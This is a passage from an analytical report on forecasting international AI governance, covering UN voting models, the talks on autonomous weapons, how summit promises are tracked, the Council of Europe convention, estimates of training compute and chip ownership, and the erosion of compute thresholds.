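The state votes yes if its support is above an upper threshold, votes no if its support is below a lower one, and abstains in between. The number *b* measures how sharply the resolution divides states along the line. The model estimates the positions, the thresholds and *b* together from thousands of votes.

If abstentions are ignored, the threshold is zero and random variation follows a standard normal distribution, a state at 0.5 has an 84% probability of voting yes on a resolution with *b* = 2, and a state at −0.5 has a 16% probability. With *b* = 0.2, the probabilities are 54% and 46%. A yes vote on the first resolution is strong evidence that a state is at 0.5 rather than −0.5, with a likelihood ratio of 5.3, compared with under 1.2 for the second.

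Older methods mostly counted how often two states voted the same way. This can mislead when the agenda changes, because a year with many resolutions on the Middle East can make the United States look more isolated even if its views haven't changed. The Assembly votes on nearly identical texts year after year, and Bailey and colleagues hold the thresholds and *b* constant for those texts. When a state changes its vote on one of them, the model therefore attributes the change to the state.

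This line mainly reflects how close states are to the US-led liberal order. A state's position on it would probably predict its vote on Russia's AI draft quite well, which is another reason not to treat that vote as a measure of opinions on AI.

AI votes are too rare to support a separate line. By May 2026, the Swiss foreign ministry's list had reached resolution number 259 of the session, but the December votes included only three resolutions mainly about AI. If a state tends to support half of all AI texts, the share it supports over five votes would typically differ from half by 22 percentage points. Most AI votes are also too lopsided to show differences among the states in the majority.

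A forecaster can learn from the handful of AI votes by predicting each state's vote from its general position and looking for states that voted differently. Poland, for example, abstained on autonomous weapons in December 2025, while nearly all of its EU partners voted yes. Poland borders Russia and may want to keep its military options open, which is probably more useful to know than another yes from a state with no plans to build such weapons. China also abstained instead of voting no with the United States and Russia, which suggests that it wanted to avoid both a commitment and an open refusal.

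Repeated resolutions are especially useful for detecting changes in a government's attitude, but only if the wording stays nearly the same. The 2025 text on military AI had new talks attached to it, so the change in the American vote may have been partly a response to those talks. The delegation's explanation makes it fairly clear that the government's attitude had changed too.

Speeches give some information that votes don't. At the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 delegations mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations raised AI than climate change or human rights. This is good evidence of attention, but the tally would count a delegation that wants to stop frontier training the same as one that wants more data centres.

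### Autonomous weapons: large majorities, no binding rules

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, are the best test of whether these majorities predict an agreement. Countries have discussed limiting them for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. In January 2024 Human Rights Watch wrote that a handful of major military powers had repeatedly used the Convention's consensus rule to stop negotiations.

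In 2023 the Convention's members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. The signs looked good by September 2026, when more than 70 states thought the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That same month, 128 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, as AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The 163 votes in the First Committee followed in October.

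The Convention's review conference met in Geneva in November. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that António Guterres, who had set 2026 as a deadline, urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026) also names India and Israel as opponents.

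The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement, while campaigners called it a delay. Nakamitsu has a point, because states could have ended the talks. But a forecast of imminent binding rules based on the 163 votes would have proved wrong within weeks.

Fewer states support stronger commitments. The 2025 Assembly resolution received 164 votes in favour, but it asked only for work "with a view to future negotiations". Just over 70 states were ready to negotiate from the draft, and seven formally proposed that negotiations begin. Some of the 70 would surely have backed that proposal, so the figure of seven understates support for it, but a forecaster should still give more weight to these two smaller figures than to the 164 votes.

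#### What majorities can achieve without the major powers

UN resolutions on AI that pass by large majorities tend to lead to meetings. The December 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons created new talks in New York that were open to every UN member. The 2025 resolution on military AI led to three days of discussion in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States didn't attend and that Russia rejected any binding measures. Participants largely agreed that they should hold more talks.

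A majority can also produce a treaty that the most important states refuse to join. In 2016 the Assembly voted to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons, and states adopted the treaty in 2017. By October 2025, 74 states had joined, none of which had nuclear weapons. The superpowers did join the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Assembly had also backed. But they had agreed on the text before the Assembly voted, so the vote did not cause their agreement.

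Without such an agreement, large majorities can vote for the same goal for decades without producing a treaty. The General Assembly has called for action to prevent an arms race in space since the early 1980s, usually with almost no opposition. The 2025 vote was 177 to 2, but there is still no treaty dedicated to preventing such an arms race.

For a limit on frontier AI, it therefore matters most whether the United States and China both voted with the majority and agreed on the text. A vote of 120 to 0 that included both would be a better sign than a vote of 180 to 2 with both opposed.

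#### Will the talks move elsewhere?

Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could take negotiations outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as opponents of land mines did in 1996. The General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote, or a group of willing states could hold its own, and 70 states would be enough to start. Frustration with the Convention's expert group led states to widen the discussion to the Assembly in 2024, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*.

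The November outcome makes an early move less likely, because governments that don't want to confront Washington or Moscow can now say they are waiting for 2028. When 42 of the states offered to negotiate in 2025, they specified that they wanted to do it within the Convention. Guterres, who pressed hard for a treaty, leaves office at the end of 2026. Some European governments that supported the mine ban are now leaving it because of the threat from Russia, so they may be reluctant to give up another weapon.

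A forecasting question could read:

> By 31 December 2028, will states begin negotiating a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons? Either the General Assembly must have convened the negotiations, or at least 30 governments must have taken part in a session whose published purpose was to negotiate such a treaty. Informal consultations do not count.

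A probability of around 20% seems reasonable, with most of it in 2028, when the new mandate runs out. The first thing to watch is whether the Assembly's next resolution on autonomous weapons calls for negotiations or only for more consultations. A call for negotiations would probably get fewer votes, but that smaller majority would be a better sign for a treaty than the earlier 163 yes votes.

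## What states promised and what they have done

States sometimes vote for an AI resolution or endorse a summit declaration and then do nothing to carry it out. The implementation gap is the difference between what a state has promised and what it has done. A small gap may suggest that a state is more likely to accept stricter agreements, depending on how much it had promised to do.

### Scoring a summit declaration

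A coder should first split the text into separate promises. In one sentence of the 2025 Paris statement, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* reproduces, participants made three: to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance, to start an international scientific panel, and to align existing efforts without duplicating them. Before looking at what happened, the coder should choose a deadline for each promise and the evidence that would count. A first meeting would show that the Dialogue had started, and a first report would show that the panel had, but the promise to align existing efforts has no obvious test.

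The table scores one commitment from each summit. CEPA's *AI Summitry* reports that the Bletchley summit encouraged governments to create AI safety institutes. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) counted the bodies that now exist in their sample in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The Seoul figures, which concern companies, come from ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) confirms that the Dialogue met and the panel reported in July 2026. The New Delhi aim comes from Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum*.

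| Commitment | Deadline | Evidence | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, 2023: create AI safety institutes | None, so July 2026 | 11 of 20 middle powers have a body that evaluates AI | Partly kept |
| Seoul, 2024: 16 companies publish plans for severe risks | Paris summit, February 2025 | 6 complied fully, 4 partly, 6 fell short | Partly kept |
| Paris, 2025: start the UN Dialogue and panel | None, so July 2026 | Both were working by then | Kept |
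| New Delhi, 2026: use real-world data to understand AI's effects | None | No agreed measure | No way to score it |

The Seoul result depends on the scoring rule. Compliance was 38% if only full compliance counts, 50% if partial compliance counts as half, and 63% if partial compliance counts in full. The Paris promise has the best score but shows the least about governments' willingness to act, because participants only reaffirmed what UN members had already agreed in the Global Digital Compact. Britain had likewise announced its own safety institute shortly before it hosted the Bletchley summit.

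A second coder should score the same promises without seeing the first coder's answers. The usual measure of their agreement, Cohen's kappa, allows for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each coder marks 14 of 20 promises as kept, and they give the same answer on 16. That is 80% agreement, but they would agree on 58% by chance, so kappa is 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52, which is only moderate. The four disagreements are worth publishing, since they probably involve the vaguest promises.

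### Trackers and their blind spots

The University of Toronto's G20 Research Group scores selected summit commitments, including one on AI from the G20's 2023 meeting in New Delhi. Its analysts give each member 1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none, then average the scores and convert the result to a percentage. A sister project does the same for the G7. If all 20 members comply only partly, the G20 scores 50%, the same as if ten comply fully and ten do nothing. A member can also avoid a −1 by announcing a programme it never funds, if analysts accept the announcement as partial compliance. And because the group chooses which commitments to score, a high average may be partly due to choosing easy ones.

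The OECD's AI Policy Navigator profiles 89 states, and their governments supply much of the information. Schwab and colleagues point out that inventories like this often record which policies exist and whether they are in force, but not what duties they impose or on whom. The Stanford AI Index counts AI bills that G20 states have passed, so it leaves out nine of the 20 jurisdictions in the Schwab study.

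The OECD also publishes reports that AI developers write about their own risk management under the Hiroshima Process, the G7's 2023 initiative on advanced AI. These reports help readers compare what companies say they do, but a well-written report may describe a test the company rarely runs.

Nobody has an official duty to track the summit promises. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the New Delhi declaration set up no mechanism for following its voluntary commitments. After that summit, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include companies and civil society groups, promised to track the commitments from all four summits. In July it announced a public hub where organisations share their own progress, and an annual independent report on whether their actions work. The report should be better evidence than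 the hub, because the organisations won't be assessing themselves.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention has the clearest record of any international AI promise because a treaty office logs each signature and ratification. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the EU. States began signing the convention on 5 September 2024, and Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified it on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), and the office had recorded no further ratifications by 26 November. The United States signed in 2024 but hasn't ratified, and China hasn't signed.

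The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Once it has them, it takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, so at least two of the next three ratifications must come from member states. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so there are fairly few likely candidates, among them Norway, Switzerland and Britain.

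To be in force by the end of 2027, the convention needs its fifth ratification by 31 August 2027. If ratifications came at random at the average pace since the convention opened (two in 27 months), the chance of three more by then would be about 3%. At the pace since early May 2026 (two in seven months), it would be about 47%. The second figure is probably too high because the seven-month period starts just before a ratification, but two ratifications are too few to tell which pace will continue.

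A forecasting question about ratifications should name the Council of Europe's treaty office as its source, because other databases can be out of date. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists all 21 signatories but hasn't yet added Bosnia's ratification.

#### What the convention leaves out

The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) doesn't cover national defence, and states don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on AI systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exemption would usually cover a company training a frontier model, so even perfect compliance wouldn't limit how capable a model the company could build.

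States can apply the convention's principles to private companies directly, as Norway has said it will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine prefers. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through its AI Act, which it had passed in June 2024, before the convention opened for signature. Ratification therefore added little to what EU law already required. The European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but this is very weak evidence of how the same politicians would vote on a cap on training.

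### Rules in twenty middle powers

Schwab and colleagues looked for domestic provisions on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, in 20 "middle powers". They define these as jurisdictions that host no frontier AI developer but influence how others use the technology. The sample includes the EU, Britain, Japan, Kenya and Peru. Five researchers read laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills published by 30 July 2026.

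The study sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a completed search found nothing in an area, the study recorded a "confirmed absence". In most trackers, readers can't tell this apart from a search that was never done. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

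A study of 20 jurisdictions found 101 relevant documents containing 382 provisions. Sixteen of the jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The gap between total and binding provisions was widest for evaluation, where 6 of 136 provisions were binding and 90 involved self-assessment. Eleven jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's could act on its findings.

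The researchers counted 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents. Three place a binding duty on companies that provide AI models or systems, and all three are EU law. Nineteen of the 27 state no consequence for failing to report. The researchers also counted 127 prohibitions, but only one concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking.

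According to the study's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but its detailed findings include Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as one such duty. A forecasting question about the spread of these duties would have to specify whether South Korea already qualifies.

The study covers what documents require, so it can't show whether anyone obeys them. In Japan, which has no binding rules in the sample, an expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Elsewhere, a binding law may go unenforced. The researchers also excluded military AI, and they based their categories partly on EU law, which partly explains the EU's high coverage. To check for one possible bias, they removed 12 documents that defined only a narrower category such as generative AI, and the main pattern remained.

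### Are the major powers converging?

The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, is more optimistic. Its report *The Essential Convergence* argues that the United States, China and six other jurisdictions are adopting complementary approaches to extreme AI risks. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* lists the shared concerns as offensive hacking, biological and chemical threats, mass manipulation and loss of human control. The Strategic Foresight Group proposes a global compact with minimum safeguards against just two outcomes: AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and an irreversible loss of control.

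The Schwab study also covers all six of the other jurisdictions, so the claim can be checked against it, and the comparison is unfavorable.

| Jurisdiction | Case for convergence | What Schwab and colleagues found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Africa | One of the eight said to be converging | No relevant provisions; the government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 |
| United Arab Emirates | A framework from G42, an Emirati company, includes escalation and transparency | No duty to report serious incidents |
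| Brazil | Has passed a law | The main AI bill is still in the legislature; binding rules cover crime, courts and elections |
| South Korea | Uses a computing threshold of about 10²⁶ operations | Confirms a threshold in binding law |

The middle column draws on ICT4Peace's announcement and on an article that GCSP republished for the report's launch. The article proposes an international threshold of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations of training compute. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the article's lower figure. Of the 17 middle powers that define general-purpose AI, 15 set no numerical threshold and cover a model if it fits a written description or produces a certain kind of content.

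The two studies partly measure different things. Schwab and colleagues deliberately left out the United States and China, and the convergence report counts company frameworks and draft policies as well as laws. Officials in many countries may worry about the same dangers. In the Schwab data, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction each appear in 11 provisions on risk assessment. But governments would probably share these worries even if each planned to regulate alone, so the shared worries only slightly raise the chance of an agreement.

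### Testing models before release

American policy in 2026 is a test of whether domestic rules come before international ones. Trump's June order told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The order focuses on cybersecurity and rejects compulsory licensing.

Five months later, Bessent said he expected talks with China to cover how to test advanced models before release. The order may not be why this domestic policy became a subject for diplomacy, because talks about dangerous models were already planned before it. In May, Bessent had told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Both the order and the diplomacy may have come from the same alarm about what new models could do.

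American CFC producers faced compulsory limits, which made them want the same rules for their competitors. AI companies in a voluntary scheme have less reason to want this, because they can leave if the delays become too costly. However, the June suspension of foreign access to two Anthropic models may make companies doubt how voluntary the scheme is.

A law from Congress would be a stronger signal. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft that would use a compute threshold to decide which models to regulate. If Congress made testing compulsory, American companies would have a clear reason to want Chinese companies to face the same delay.

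A forecaster could ask:

> By 31 December 2027, will the US and Chinese governments publish matching commitments to have frontier models tested for named dangers before release? Both commitments must appear in official texts. A promise only to discuss testing does not count.

If states reach an agreement while the American scheme is still voluntary, compulsory domestic rules were not a necessary first step. If Congress passes compulsory rules first and an agreement follows, that would fit the theory that such rules must come first, but one case couldn't rule out that something else caused both.

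### Do kept promises predict harder ones?

In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states comply with most treaties largely because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it moves states from what they would otherwise have done. States can usually gain more by cheating on deeper agreements, so those agreements need stronger punishments to hold.

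Suppose 20 governments each promise to create a body for testing AI, and 16 do so, a compliance rate of 80%. If 14 of those 16 had already planned to create one, the promise can have changed the behaviour of at most 2 of the other 6 governments. Most trackers report the compliance rate because measuring the promise's effect requires knowing what governments would have done without it. Coders can estimate this by checking budgets and bills from before the promise.

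Even treaties with legal force often change little. *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies and found consistent success only for treaties on trade and finance. For other subjects, including security and human rights, enforcement was the only treaty design feature that showed potential to improve results. The enforcement that would make a limit on AI effective could also make states less willing to sign it.

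Weak agreements sometimes lead to stronger ones, as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer did, but the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspection system after more than 50 years.

A broken promise may be stronger evidence than a kept one about whether a state will later accept a limit on AI. Suppose that states which will accept a limit keep 90% of their easy promises, and that other states keep 80%. A kept promise then has a likelihood ratio of 1.125 and raises a 5% forecast of acceptance to only 5.6%, while a broken one has a ratio of 0.5 and lowers the forecast to 2.6%. The most informative promise to watch would be one that requires a government to give something up, such as a commitment by Washington or Beijing to delay the release of a national champion's model until foreign experts had seen the test results.

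## Counting large training runs and the holders of computing power

The twenty middle powers in the Schwab study host no frontier AI developer, so a limit on frontier AI could begin without most of them. The governments and companies it would need depend on who trains the largest models and who controls the chips.

An agreement is easier to reach when fewer states have to accept it. If twenty states each had an independent 90% chance of accepting the terms, the chance that all of them would accept is only 12%, compared with 81% for two such states. An agreement with fewer parties is also easier to monitor, because two parties form one pair that may want to inspect each other, while twenty form 190. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, one advantage of export controls is that they keep chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments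 whose participation is crucial.

The argument assumes that states in a small group are about as willing to accept an agreement as states in a large one. Twenty states that each independently had a 95% chance of accepting would all accept 36% of the time. If the United States and China had only a 10% chance of both accepting, that pair would be harder to bring together than the twenty. The other states also couldn't go ahead without them, whereas a group of twenty might go ahead without one reluctant member. Export controls reduce the number of chip holders, but they can also make agreement harder by giving Beijing a reason to distrust Washington.

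### Estimating the size of a training run

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the main public databases, describes the methods in *Estimation*. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve, typically 30–50% in large runs, because they spend time waiting for data. Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) on 30,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip that can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilisation:

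30,000 × 8,640,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The total is 7.8 × 10²⁵ at 30% utilisation and 1.3 × 10²⁶ at 50%, so someone who knew everything except the utilisation couldn't tell whether this run had passed 10²⁶.

The other main method multiplies the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about four more. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the details, because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation.

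When a company publishes none of this, Epoch AI estimates the training compute from the model's test scores. It checked this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest Llama 3 model, which used 3.8 × 10²⁵, and its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

Epoch AI labels its estimates according to their margin of error at 90% confidence. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. If a speculative estimate is 10²⁶, the true value could therefore be anywhere from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷.

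### The largest models

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP runs to mid-2025 and contains 33 models from 12 developers. It also names 22 models that might also exceed that threshold.

| Developer | Country | Models above 10²⁵ | Of which estimated above 10²⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | United States | 8 | – |
| Google | United States | 6 | – |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 | 1 |
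| Meta | United States | 2 | – |
| xAI | United States | 2 | 1 |
| Inflection | United States | 2 | – |
| Nvidia | United States | 1 | – |
| Zhipu | China | 2 | – |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | – |
| Huawei | China | 1 | – |
| Mistral | France | 2 | – |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | – |

The two models above 10²⁶ are xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI has since estimated Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶, the largest known run. No later full count seems to be public. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028.

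These totals depend on what counts as a model. Epoch AI's projection counts each new training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built by training V3 further, count as one model. A regulator who counted every released version would get a higher number.

Counting only models near the frontier gives a much smaller group. By mid-2025, five developers, all American, had trained a model with at least a tenth of Grok 3's estimated compute: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. But this count is a poor guide to who would have to join an agreement, because it leaves out Chinese developers, who get good results from less compute. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had the hacking ability that the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier.

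### Who holds the chips

China's share of the world's AI computing power is about 15%, 10% or 5%, depending on the measure.

| Measure | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance of 500 large AI clusters, early 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Chips delivered since 2022, by country | 72% | 10% |
| Chips owned at the end of 2025, by owner's nationality | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% |

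The first row comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and its shares match those in the UN panel's report. The paper's dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and Epoch AI has since retired it (Epoch AI, *GPU clusters*). The second row comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The third, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), is the best measure of what Chinese companies legally own, but it probably understates what they can use because it leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power they rent abroad.

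Ownership of AI computing power is becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63% of the world's total in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google has about a quarter, equivalent to 5 million H100 chips.

The companies that train the best-known models are mostly tenants. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the five largest American developers were using at the end of 2025:

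| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million |

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, these five developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest serves cloud customers or recommends posts and advertisements. Inspectors who watched only the five developers would therefore miss most of the chips that someone could use for a secret training run.

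The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest known AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, has computing power equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. If all of that computing power were used for one training run at 40% utilisation, the run would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days.

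Counting large sites could still miss large training runs, because developers can split a run between smaller sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each could together perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month if linking them didn't reduce efficiency. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that large runs will stay in a few big data centres while they are legal and spread out if states ban them. If so, a count made before an agreement would be least reliable once the agreement took effect.

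### What outsiders can't see

Public counts omit models that companies haven't announced. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that in December 2026 Anthropic published charts including three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model was well ahead of anything the company had released.

Information about Chinese developers is especially scarce. Epoch AI's estimates of computing power by user don't yet cover them, and its ownership figures group all Chinese companies together. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024, but doubts that smuggling totals the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with the American owners. Its *AI Chip Owners* also assigns a significant minority of the world's chips to unnamed "other" customers.

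Even the estimates for well-known models may be badly wrong. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ FLOP, and said that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. The largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them. A forum user who makes such estimates, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, halved a guess about the hardware behind one series of Claude models, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

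Kaplan's disclosure also casts doubt on Epoch AI's figure for Claude Opus 4, although that model came out in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the model's training compute was probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. If the true figure is below 10²⁶, all the known runs above that level belong to xAI.

### How many actors a strict limit would cover

Scher and colleagues propose a staged path to an agreement with much lower compute thresholds than any current law. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times that of the proposed ban, and the California and New York laws use 10²⁶, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining frontier model*. Those laws impose duties on developers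 but don't ban the training.

The limits on training and hardware support each other. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a single hidden set is little threat to the ban. But they would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so the chip rule wouldn't prevent small unapproved runs. A hundred hidden sets could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if they were perfectly linked.

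| Limit | Actors with models or chips above it today |
| --- | --- |
| Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | At least 15 developers in four countries |
| Monitoring from 10²² FLOP | Probably hundreds of developers |
| No more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | Probably thousands of owners |

The first figure includes DeepSeek, Alibaba and 01.AI as well as the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list, because each of the three has trained a model using between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. It is a minimum, since nobody has searched for models in that range as thoroughly as for larger ones.

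The other two are guesses. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP in May 2025, but many developers made several of them. A run of 10²³ FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so one of 10²² should cost tens of thousands, which many university departments could afford. Google's share of chips implies a world total of around 20 million H100-equivalents. If 1% of these belonged to owners who held 100 each on average, there would be 2,000 such owners.

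The number of actors depends heavily on where negotiators set the limit. Two governments could agree on a strict limit, but enforcing it would involve laboratories, cloud companies and universities in dozens of countries. Scher and colleagues want all states to join eventually, but want rule changes to require the consent of only a few.

### Why a fixed threshold loses meaning

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a result that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves sixfold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three other estimates, all roughly threefold or fourfold a year.

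| Yearly improvement | Compute after two years for a result that takes 10²⁶ today | Time until it takes 10²⁴ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 4 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 years |

If training efficiency improves at the sixfold rate, a cap of 10²⁶ that prevents a dangerous ability today would stop preventing it almost immediately. Even a ban at 10²⁴ would stop working within three years, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on more efficient training.

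The calculation may overstate how quickly this happens. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In the article's invented example, one technique improves efficiency fourfold at 10²⁵ FLOP but only 1.1-fold at 10²⁰. Gains measured at the frontier would then partly disappear in smaller runs, so a low cap would last longer than the table suggests.

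Compute can also be a poor guide to how capable models are at a given time. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

To keep covering models with the same abilities, regulators would have to lower a compute threshold as efficiency improves, by a factor of six each year on the highest estimate. But they would have to raise it about fivefold each year to keep covering only the few largest runs, because frontier training compute has grown that fast. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs instead of 10²⁶ since June 2026, as Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish added that the higher threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing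 AI models, outside the rules.

People who favour a verified pause disagree about how much Anthropic's figures matter. backslashN thinks they are bad news for plans that rely on monitoring compute, including the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, because unmonitored chips could become dangerous much sooner. The estimator who halved the Claude guess replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. That user guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods are three times as efficient, so matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, far more than a small hidden cluster could manage. This is a fair reply for 2026, but another threefold gain in efficiency would reduce the compute needed to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

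OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. More efficient methods lower the loss, so they wouldn't make this kind of limit outdated in the same way. But Kaplan points out that loss doesn't reflect the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Inspectors would also need access to the model to measure loss, which they don't need to count chips.

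### Which count to watch

| Count | Latest figure | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training runs above 10²⁵ | 33 by mid-2025 | Rising fast |
| Developers with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute | 5 by mid-2025 | Unclear |
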